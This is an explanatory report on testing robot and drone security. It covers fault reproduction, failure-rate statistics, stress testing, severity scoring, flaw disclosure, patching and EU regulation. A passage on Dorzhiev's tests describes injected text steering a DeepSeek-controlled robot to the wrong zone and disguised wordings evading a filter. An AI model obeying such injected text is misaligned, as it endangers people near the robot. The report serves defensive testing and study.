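### A rescue drone that had passed its earlier tests

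Chambers and colleagues provide a rare count of how many simulated failures recur on a real drone. They tested Drone Response, a control system for search-and-rescue drones that their own group had been developing for eight years. Their fuzzer, SaFUZZ, ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours and found eight genuine faults, one of them in PX4. The development team had found only one of the eight in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

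They then tried to reproduce six of the faults on a six-rotor drone outdoors. They left out one that depended on GPS noise they couldn't control and another that required a risky landing. One researcher watched the software's state on a screen and told a pilot when to change modes, and the pilot stood ready to take over.

| Fault in simulation | What the real drone did |
|---|---|
| Ignored a command to land while hovering | Began to land, then flew on to its next waypoint |
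| Ignored the pilot's attempt to take control during take-off | Kept taking off |
| Switched back and forth between landing and following its program | Did the same and nearly crashed before the pilot recovered it |
| Ignored a command to return home during take-off | Ignored it |
| Ignored the pilot after crossing a geofence, until it had landed | Did not repeat the fault |
| Ignored the pilot after a geofence warning | Obeyed at once |

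A geofence is a virtual boundary that triggers a warning or a safety response when the drone crosses it. Both faults that did not recur involved geofences, and Chambers and colleagues concluded that their simulator modelled geofences poorly. In the field tests, the real drone also often registered a breach earlier than expected, which had not happened in the simulator.

Six faults is a small sample. The standard 95% confidence interval for four out of six runs from about 22% to 96%, too wide to establish a general rate. Chambers and colleagues also report one outcome per fault, not a count over repeated flights. If a fault occurs on 65% of real flights, a single flight has a 35% chance of missing it, so the two geofence faults might still be real.

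Zhou and colleagues report using a real drone running PX4 to validate all 14 dangerous settings that UAVConfigFuzzer found. These faults lie in the calculation of the planned path, which depends little on wind or sensor noise, so they should carry over to a real drone more easily than failures that depend on exact timing or the drone's surroundings.

It is hard to tell from published bug collections what share of known robot bugs a simulator can reproduce. For *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025), Liao, Zheng and colleagues collected 885 bugs from 80 software projects for AI-controlled robots. They included a bug only if they could reproduce it or if the report came with pictures or video of someone else reproducing it. Building the collection took six person-months because so many bugs were hard to reproduce.

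*Avis* (2021), an older study of ArduPilot and PX4, began with 394 bug reports and kept 215. The discarded reports included some that were too vague to reproduce. A reproduction rate calculated from either collection would be too high, because the cases hardest to reproduce are missing.

Simulators have bugs too. Of the 885 bugs, 40 made the simulation contradict real physics. Simulators can also miss real faults that depend on parts they don't include, which is why the AI agents described earlier could not test 235 of their 428 hypotheses about drone software.

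### What a series of clean trials can prove

Suppose a robot passes 20 trials without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero, because a robot that fails occasionally may pass 20 times by luck. If it fails with probability p in each independent trial, then:

chance of n clean trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

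For 20 trials the bound is about 14%. In other words, a robot that fails one time in seven still has roughly a 5% chance of passing all 20. For larger numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 trials in which it never occurs. Chambers and colleagues' simulations took about 80 seconds per test, so 3,000 would take 67 hours of computing. The same number of real flights would take 750 hours at 15 minutes each, including setup and battery changes. If the failure occurs once, the tester needs about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim.

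The best-known use of this calculation is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive this far without a death:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Large robotaxi fleets can cover that distance much faster, but their operators update the software along the way. Miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one, as Waymo's school-bus failures after a routine release showed.

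Likewise, an attack that succeeds in all five trials could have a true success rate as low as 55%. In Dorzhiev's tests, one style of injected text moved DeepSeek's robot to the wrong zone in five out of five trials, but in only 61 out of 100. An attack with a true rate of 61% has about an 8% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08). Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs, which in this case gave a 95% interval of 51% to 71%.

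### When 570 trials are worth 19

All these formulas assume that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Dorzhiev's test of disguised attacks badly violates this assumption, because its 570 trials repeated only 19 wordings, and two of those wordings produced all 58 successes. The standard formula still gives a narrow 95% interval of about 8% to 13%.

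After seeing the first result for a wording, anyone could predict the other 29 almost perfectly, so the repeats add very little information. Statisticians adjust for this as follows:

effective number of trials = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of trials, m is the number of repeats in each group, and ρ measures how closely the repeats in a group agree. If the repeats are unrelated, ρ is 0 and all 570 trials count. If they always agree, ρ is 1 and the effective number of trials is 570 / 30, or 19. The results here are very close to the second case.

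Treating each wording as one trial gives two successes out of 19, or 10.5%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 33%. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because Dorzhiev wrote the wordings by hand and did not draw them at random from everything an attacker might say. Trying 300 new wordings once or twice each would reveal far more about the filter than repeating the same 19.

Physical tests have the same problem. Twenty flights with one drone on one calm afternoon share a compass calibration, a set of motors and the weather. They might show that this drone behaves consistently in those conditions, but they are much weaker evidence about a fleet in winter. A tester with time for 20 flights will usually learn more by flying each of four drones once a day for five days.

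### How an attacker changes the question

In normal use, how often a failure happens depends partly on how often the conditions for it arise:

failure rate = how often the conditions arise × failure rate under those conditions

An attacker who can create the conditions for a failure raises the probability of those conditions to 1. Suppose a drone crashes 80% of the time after a particular sequence of commands, and ordinary operators send that sequence once in 100,000 flights. The manufacturer would see about one crash in 125,000 flights and might reasonably leave the fault for later. An attacker with access to the command link could send the sequence deliberately and crash the drone in 80% of attempts.

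In the set of tests by Chambers and colleagues that covered pilots taking control, only 10 of 3,600 simulated runs (0.3%) ended in a failure. But when the researchers concentrated on mode changes in the first second of take-off, all 20 runs failed. Neither figure is the failure rate in ordinary flying, since pilots rarely change modes at that moment. An attacker who knew about the fault could time an attack for take-off, when the pilot is least able to intervene.

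Trials without failures under ordinary conditions are weak evidence that a system is secure. A drone could complete 3,000 normal deliveries and still have a setting that reliably makes it fall.

Attackers can often try more than once, too. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, then the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 92%:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

This applies to an attack that depends on lucky timing, as long as nobody notices the first 49 attempts, but not to a wording that consistently has no effect on the robot's model.

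A useful report therefore keeps the two numbers separate. It lists the conditions the failure needs, identifies which ones an outsider can create, and gives the failure rate once they are all in place. For example, an attacker can still exploit a failure that needs both a false GPS signal and a strong crosswind, but only when that wind is blowing.

### Finding rare failures without waiting for them

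Thousands of random simulations may never produce a failure that needs an unusual combination of events. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to choose disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors, one moment at a time. The algorithm earns a higher score for getting closer to a failure and loses points for choosing unlikely disturbances. That penalty is the main difference from a traffic search that looks only for danger.

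For gusts that follow a bell curve, the penalty for each one could be:

penalty = (gust speed)² / (2σ²)

Here σ is the typical gust speed. If σ is 2 metres per second, a single gust of 8 metres per second adds a penalty of 64 / 8, or 8 points. Three gusts of 4 metres per second add 2 points each, or 6 in total. If either would crash the drone, the algorithm selects the three smaller gusts, which are about seven times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4).

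The result is the most likely path to failure that the algorithm found. It isn't the probability of failure, because many other sequences of gusts might also crash the drone. A search that finds no failures may have missed ones that exist. For a security test, it makes sense to drop the penalty for anything an attacker controls and keep it for the weather, so that the search looks for an attack that works in fairly ordinary weather.

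Importance sampling does estimate a probability. The tester deliberately simulates dangerous conditions too often, then gives each failure less weight to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed runs) / (number of runs)

weight = how common the conditions are in reality / how common they are in the test

Suppose severe gusts occur on one flight in 1,000, and a tester includes them in 500 of 1,000 simulated flights. The drone crashes in 100 of those 500 flights and in none of the others. Each crash has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one crash in 5,000 flights. With ordinary random sampling, 1,000 simulations would probably have produced no crashes.

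The estimate can still be badly wrong. The 500 flights without severe gusts had no crashes, but by the earlier rule their true crash rate could be as high as 0.6%, which is 30 times the estimate. Importance sampling works well only if the tester already knows roughly where the failures are, and adaptive stress testing can help find them. The estimate is also for the simulated drone, so any error in the simulator affects it.

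The calculation also requires an estimate of how often each condition occurs in practice. Weather records can supply that for gusts, but there is no comparable record of how often someone will attack a particular drone in a particular way. Testers can estimate how often an attack works when someone tries it, but they usually have no sound basis for estimating how often someone will try it.

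## Rating severity, reporting the flaw and getting it repaired

A maker has to decide which flaw to repair first without knowing how often anyone will try to exploit each one. Most makers and testers rank flaws by CVSS, the standard 0 to 10 severity score, which measures how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and what they can then do to a computer system. Its designers had conventional computers in mind, so the score for a flaw in a robot gives little idea of how badly the robot could hurt someone.

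### How CVSS arrives at a number

Version 3 of CVSS, still common in records of robot flaws, adds two parts together. If the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the formulas are:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

C (confidentiality) is whether the attacker can read data, I (integrity) is whether they can change data or behaviour, and A (availability) is whether they can stop the system from working. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The scorer adds the two parts, caps the total at 10 and rounds up to one decimal place.

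In *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018) score a flaw in robots made by Robotis that let anyone on the robot's network move its joints without logging in. Exploitability is 3.89, based on factors of 0.85 for a network attack vector, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 for needing no privileges and 0.85 for needing no help from a user. Impact is 5.18, because the attacker can change or stop the robot's movements but can't read private data. The total is 9.06, which rounds up to 9.1, or critical. If the attacker had to be nearby, the attack vector factor would fall to 0.62 and the total score to 8.1.

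The affected robots were mostly toys and teaching aids. The formula has no term for a robot's weight, speed or tools, so an industrial arm with the same flaw would also score 9.1.

Their other example is a device that plugs into a car's diagnostic port and comes with the password "password". An attacker could use it to make the car crash, yet it scores 7.6, partly because the scorers oddly rated the loss of integrity as low. A high rating would raise the score to 8.3, still below the toy robots' scores.

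CVSS also gives physical attacks a weight of only 0.2, on the assumption that strangers can't get near the computer. That assumption is reasonable for a server in a locked room but not for a delivery robot on a pavement.

### Four robot flaws ranked by score

| Flaw | CVSS score | Where the attacker must be | A plausible serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower: debugging service with no password | 10.0 | Connected to the mower | Cuts from the blades |
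| HOBOT window cleaner: controls with no login | 9.1 | Within Bluetooth range | The robot falls on someone below |
| Vision 60 robot dog: open administration page | 8.7 | On the robot's internal Wi-Fi | The robot knocks someone down |
| Unitree robots: flaw in Bluetooth Wi-Fi setup | 7.3 | Within Bluetooth range | A humanoid strikes or falls on someone |

The Unitree flaw has the lowest score, although it gives root access to humanoids and can spread from one robot to another. The mower's 10.0 reflects root access without a password, and a printer with the same open service could get the same score. Whether a humanoid is more dangerous than a falling window-cleaning robot depends on who is nearby, which the CVSS base score leaves out.

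Small differences between these scores mean little, because different people scored the flaws and did not all use the same version of CVSS. The Vision 60 score in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026) uses version 4.0. A maker who repaired flaws strictly in order of score would still leave the humanoids until last.

### A score designed for robots

Mayoral Vilches and colleagues, who worked for Alias Robotics and IOActive, proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) as an extension of CVSS 3. It adds a safety value to the impact formula:

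impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A) + 1.2 × H]

H is 0 if the flaw poses no physical danger, 0.15 if it could damage the surroundings and 0.35 if it could hurt a person. RVSS also distinguishes robots in public places from those in restricted or isolated areas. It multiplies exploitability by up to 1.5 for old flaws, on the grounds that the maker should have repaired them by now.

For the toy robots, the researchers judged that an attacker would need both a nearby network and physical access to a restricted place such as a home, which reduces the score from 9.1 to 6.4. The flaw's age raises it to 6.6, and possible damage to the surroundings raises it to 7.7. Deciding that the toys could hurt a person would alone raise the score to 9.3 and change the rating from "high" to "critical". RVSS has no scale for how serious the injury would be.

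RVSS also tends to give the maximum score. A flaw in the VGo telepresence robot goes from 8.8 to 10 under RVSS, even though Mayoral Vilches and colleagues say the slow-moving robot poses little danger. A flaw that gives a nearby attacker full control of a robot that could hurt someone, without a login, would score 10.7 before the cap, so the flaws in the window cleaner and the humanoids could both get 10. That would correct the low score for the Unitree flaw but would not help a maker choose between the flaws.

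RVSS is more useful for shared software. CVSS 3 can score a library flaw at zero if it does no direct harm. RVSS rates the flaw by its reasonable worst case in a finished robot, so a ROS 2 middleware fault that scored zero under CVSS scored 5.9 under RVSS.

The published description leaves some details unresolved, including an age factor given as 1.2 in the definition and 1.1 in an example. The system has also had limited influence, even on its creators. Alias Robotics and IOActive used CVSS when they tested the three consumer robots in 2026.

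### Safety in CVSS 4.0

Version 4.0 of CVSS, released in 2023, mentions injury in two places. FIRST, which maintains the standard, called the new safety metrics part of "a key enhancement" for industrial and connected devices, according to SecurityWeek.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* divides its metrics into four groups. The base group covers features of the flaw that stay constant, and the threat group covers factors such as whether attackers are already using the flaw. An operator can use the environmental group to adjust the score for a particular site. The supplemental group holds extra information that does not change the final score, according to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*.

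The supplemental safety metric can be set to "present", "negligible" or "not defined". Rapid7 (2023) explains that the first two rely on the injury categories in IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems. "Present" covers harm ranging from one person's major injury to many deaths, so a tester can use it to flag a danger but not to rank two dangerous robots.

The environmental safety value does affect the score. Operators can select it when an attack could predictably injure a person, according to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*. A warehouse that keeps people away from its robots and a hospital whose patients walk among them can therefore score the same flaw differently. This is sensible, but it relies on operators calculating an environmental score, which the owner of a robot vacuum is unlikely to do. Public records often give only the base score. The 8.7 for the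 Vision 60 is a base score, although INCIBE states that an attacker can control the robot's movement and its emergency stop.

A tester can make up for much of this by publishing the score with a plain statement of the worst injury they consider realistic, where a person would have to be to be hurt, and whether they triggered the movement or only inferred that it was possible. The hazard analysis from the start of the test already contains most of that information.

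### What the new database can show

The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched the new database of robot flaws on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the main results of its first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaw open to network attack with no login or action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
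| Robot flaw with possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |
| Robot flaw with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |

The 1,134 assessed records behind the 79.1% figure cover drones and AI software as well as robots. The database includes only publicly disclosed weaknesses, so it leaves out flaws that nobody has found and flaws that makers repaired without an announcement. It probably also over-represents cheap, popular robots such as Unitree's. A buyer therefore can't use the percentages to estimate the chance that a particular robot is vulnerable.

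The group, which had help from the security firm VicOne, judged the safety effects itself. According to a description on the competition site CTFtime, the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 organise the related Robotic Hacking Village. They know the subject, but a security firm has a commercial interest in robots seeming dangerous. Two outside teams could check the ratings by rating the same 255 records separately and publishing how often they agree.

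### Accidents, attacks and demonstrations

Robots have killed people by accident. In June 2016, a young worker at the Ajin USA car-parts plant in Alabama entered a robot's work area to deal with a fault, and the machine restarted and crushed her to death. IOActive cites this death, though it gives the year as 2015, and argues that a deliberate attack could have the same result. The accident is good evidence of the harm an industrial robot can do to a person, but not of how often attackers will try to cause it.

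The clearest case of a malicious attack on home robots involved Ecovacs vacuums in 2024. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that intruders had taken over machines in several US cities. One intruder shouted racist abuse through a vacuum's speaker at a family in Minnesota, and another used a vacuum to chase a dog. The attackers controlled the machines' movement, but the reported harm was fear and loss of privacy, and nobody was hurt.

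Demonstrations have come closer to injuring people. In May 2026 Andreas Makris, one of the researchers behind UniPwn, controlled Yarbo lawnmowers in the United States from Germany. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, reports that he nearly ran over an editor from The Verge. The case shows that an attacker need not be nearby to endanger someone with an internet-connected machine. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that a hacked robot stabbed a "human" hand, also in a test.

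IOActive argues that robot flaws are urgent because they can harm people nearby, whereas a flaw in a web application leaks data. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* likewise argues that control over the physical world increases the potential for harm. An injury can't be undone the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup. If the flaw is in a shared cloud service, one attacker might also move thousands of machines at once.

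The opposing argument is that outside war, where armies routinely jam and hijack drones, publicly known attacks on robots have mostly threatened privacy and money. Attackers can sell stolen data or demand a ransom, but they gain little from making a stranger's robot vacuum hit furniture. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that they will target login details, cloud services and update channels. IOActive's own early example of a profitable attack was ransomware, which it demonstrated on SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots in 2018. The ransomware disrupted the robots' work and disabled their factory reset, so it threatened the owner's business.

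The lack of known injuries from attacks is only weak reassurance. Investigators may record an attack as a malfunction, particularly if the robot keeps poor logs, and until recently few homes had a machine strong enough to hurt an adult. Still, not every robot flaw should be treated as a threat to life. Recorded Future describes an exposed interface on Unitree's older Go1 robot dog that let strangers view an online robot's camera without logging in. They could take full control, and potentially hurt someone, only if the owner had left the default credentials in place, so the privacy problem affected more owners than the physical danger did.

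A maker can often stop a camera leak by taking the service offline for a day. But if a flaw lets strangers move a machine near people, the owner may also need to stop using the machine until it is repaired, and the maker has to explain how to do that safely.

### What happens when researchers report a flaw

In 2017 Cerrudo and Apa reported their findings to six robot makers, and four replied. According to IOActive, two said they would repair the flaws but never did, and one flaw was patched more than a year later. Only Rethink Robotics appears to have repaired its major problems within weeks.

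Unitree's response changed considerably between 2025 and 2026. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company about UniPwn in May 2025 and say that it stopped replying in July. They made the attack public on 20 September, according to IEEE Spectrum. About nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the repairs and would release updates.

Unitree fixed the cloud service flaw in UniBLEed in July 2026, before Laflamme published the details on 27 August. When The Hacker News covered the flaws in August, nobody had verified which firmware versions were safe. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that this version should block the attack, though Laflamme has not tested it. He praised the company's security team and received $6,700 in bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws.

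That is a clear improvement, but a bounty doesn't guarantee a repair. Unitree still expected to leave the separate messaging flaw in the research version of its Go2 robot dog.

Hypershell, the exoskeleton maker, refused to accept security reports at all, so a researcher who finds a flaw in its products can report it only to a government agency or the public.

An agency can publish a warning about a flaw, but it depends on the maker to patch it. INCIBE issued the Vision 60 record on 27 July 2026, and its advisory still listed no solution when Modern Robotics & A.I. described it on 4 December. Operators at least know to keep strangers off the robot's internal Wi-Fi. SharkNinja's repair was easier because the excessive permissions were on its cloud service. The company corrected them by 20 July 2026 without asking owners to install anything.

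### Whether to publish the working attack

Many researchers give a maker a deadline and publish the flaw when it expires. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* defends a 90-day limit. It argues that pressure for faster repairs leaves criminals less time to exploit a flaw, and that robots need this pressure because they can cause physical harm. Unitree's response to UniPwn fits this argument, since the company announced its repairs only after the public disclosure. Publishing the details also lets other researchers check the claim and owners test their own machines.

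The argument against publishing working attack code is that a robot may stay vulnerable long after the disclosure deadline. Unlike a browser, which can update itself overnight, a robot may be switched off in a shed or need a visit from a technician. People also reuse published attacks. Laflamme and Ruikai used UniPwn to get into their Go2, and a criminal could have done the same.

A common compromise is to announce the affected models and safety advice immediately, then release the working attack code after most owners have the repair. Delaying the code gives less protection than it used to. An AI agent found serious flaws in three consumer robots starting from just their names, so a detailed public description may be enough for an agent to rebuild the attack. But withholding everything would leave owners unable to protect themselves.

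The best time to publish depends on where the repair has to happen. Once a maker has fixed a flaw on its own server, releasing the details puts few owners at risk. If every robot needs new firmware, the researcher should check how many have installed it before publishing. If the maker refuses to act and the flaw could injure someone, there is a strong case for warning the public promptly, though the warning need not include working exploit code.

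### Why a repair can cause another failure

A software update can change how a robot moves. PX4's motion-sensor drivers usually pass on readings 250 times a second, or once every 4 milliseconds. If a security patch added 5 milliseconds of checking to each reading, the software would fall behind, and the drone might become unstable even though the patch blocked the attack.

Even a simple range check can cause problems if a patch makes an autopilot reject a dangerous setting that a drone already has stored. If the software silently replaces the value with the default, the drone may turn or brake differently on its next flight. If the software doesn't start, the operator can't use the drone. The developers have to choose one of these behaviors, then test it with different loads and in different weather.

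Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, who built PGFuzz, also created *PGPatch* (2022), a tool that writes repairs. It starts from a formula for the rule that the autopilot broke, determines the type of change needed, finds a place for it in the code, then generates and tests the patch. For the ArduPilot parachute bug, the patch would add the missing checks on flight mode and climbing. PGPatch repaired 258 of 297 bugs in three autopilots, or about 87%. It can't detect a mistake in the rule, so a badly written formula could produce a patch that enforces the wrong behaviour.

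*PatchVerif* (2023), from the same group, checks existing patches. It runs the unpatched and patched software through the same simulated situations and varies the inputs to maximize the difference in movement. A trained classifier then classifies the difference as a sign of a faulty patch or not. This is useful because a patch can block the original attack and still make the drone overshoot its turns.

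In tests on ArduPilot and PX4, PatchVerif caught 92.1% of the faulty patches, and 97.9% of its alarms were correct. It also found 115 new bugs. Developers acknowledged 103 of them and had fixed 51 by publication. The share of correct alarms would probably be lower in everyday use, because most patches are sound. If half of the patches in the tests were faulty but only one in 20 is faulty in ordinary development, about 71% of the alarms would be correct. That is accurate enough to choose which patches a person should examine first, but not to reject patches automatically.

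TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, the operating system of Universal Robots' factory arms, that let attackers run commands without logging in. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Factories running outdated versions remain exposed until they install the patch, but updating an arm can mean stopping production and checking the whole work area again. In the meantime, the operator can put the robots on a separate network so that an intruder on an office computer can't reach them.

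The update system may need repair first. IOActive reports that the exoskeleton's firmware had only a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A checksum catches most accidental damage, but an attacker can alter the file and calculate a new one. A digital signature would prevent this. To add signatures to robots already in use, the maker has to deliver the first update through the insecure system.

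Robots also have to install updates at a safe moment. A drone must not restart in flight, and a window-cleaning robot must keep its pump running. If the power fails during an update, the robot needs a working older version to return to. But an attacker who can force it to install any older version can bring back a flaw the maker had already repaired, much as researchers did with the Go2. A robot therefore needs to accept a recent backup but refuse versions with known serious flaws.

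### What the law requires of makers

| Rule | Robots it covers | Date | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Road vehicles | All new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 | Manage security risks throughout the vehicle's life |
| EU radio equipment rules | Many internet-connected products with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | 1 August 2025 | Protect networks, personal data and payments |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules | Most connected products, including those already sold | 11 September 2026 | Report flaws that attackers are using and severe security incidents |
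| EU Machinery Regulation | Industrial robots and other machinery | 20 January 2027 | Prevent foreseeable attacks from creating a hazard |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main rules | Most connected products sold from then on | 11 December 2027 | Design securely, supply updates and handle reports |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. "Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that a malicious person used the flaw on a system without its owner's permission. A researcher who breaks into their own robot therefore does not trigger these deadlines, even if the robot could hurt someone. A case like the takeover of the Ecovacs vacuums might trigger them today if the intruders had used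 a flaw, but Ecovacs blamed passwords stolen elsewhere for at least one of the intrusions.

The act's main rules address researchers' problems more directly. From December 2027 a maker will need a policy for handling reports and a contact address for them, so a refusal like Hypershell's would be hard to reconcile with selling new products in the EU. Britain already requires makers of connected consumer products to publish a contact point. The EU act also requires security updates for at least five years in most cases, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where technically feasible, makers must supply security updates separately from updates that add features. Robot operators should then have fewer changes in movement to check when they install an urgent repair.

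The Machinery Regulation comes closest to treating a security flaw as a cause of injury, because it requires a machine's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks that could create a hazardous situation. The regulation excludes road vehicles, aircraft and many household appliances, so it will matter more for a factory arm or a humanoid than for a robot vacuum.

Carmakers have separate duties because the Cyber Resilience Act exempts vehicles covered by EU type-approval law. Regulation 155 requires them to monitor attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Regulation 156 covers software updates and requires that a vehicle be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if an update fails. The United States applies neither regulation and relies on recalls for safety defects, which can include security flaws. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4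 million vehicles in 2015 after two researchers remotely interfered with a Jeep on a highway, although no criminal was known to have used the flaw.
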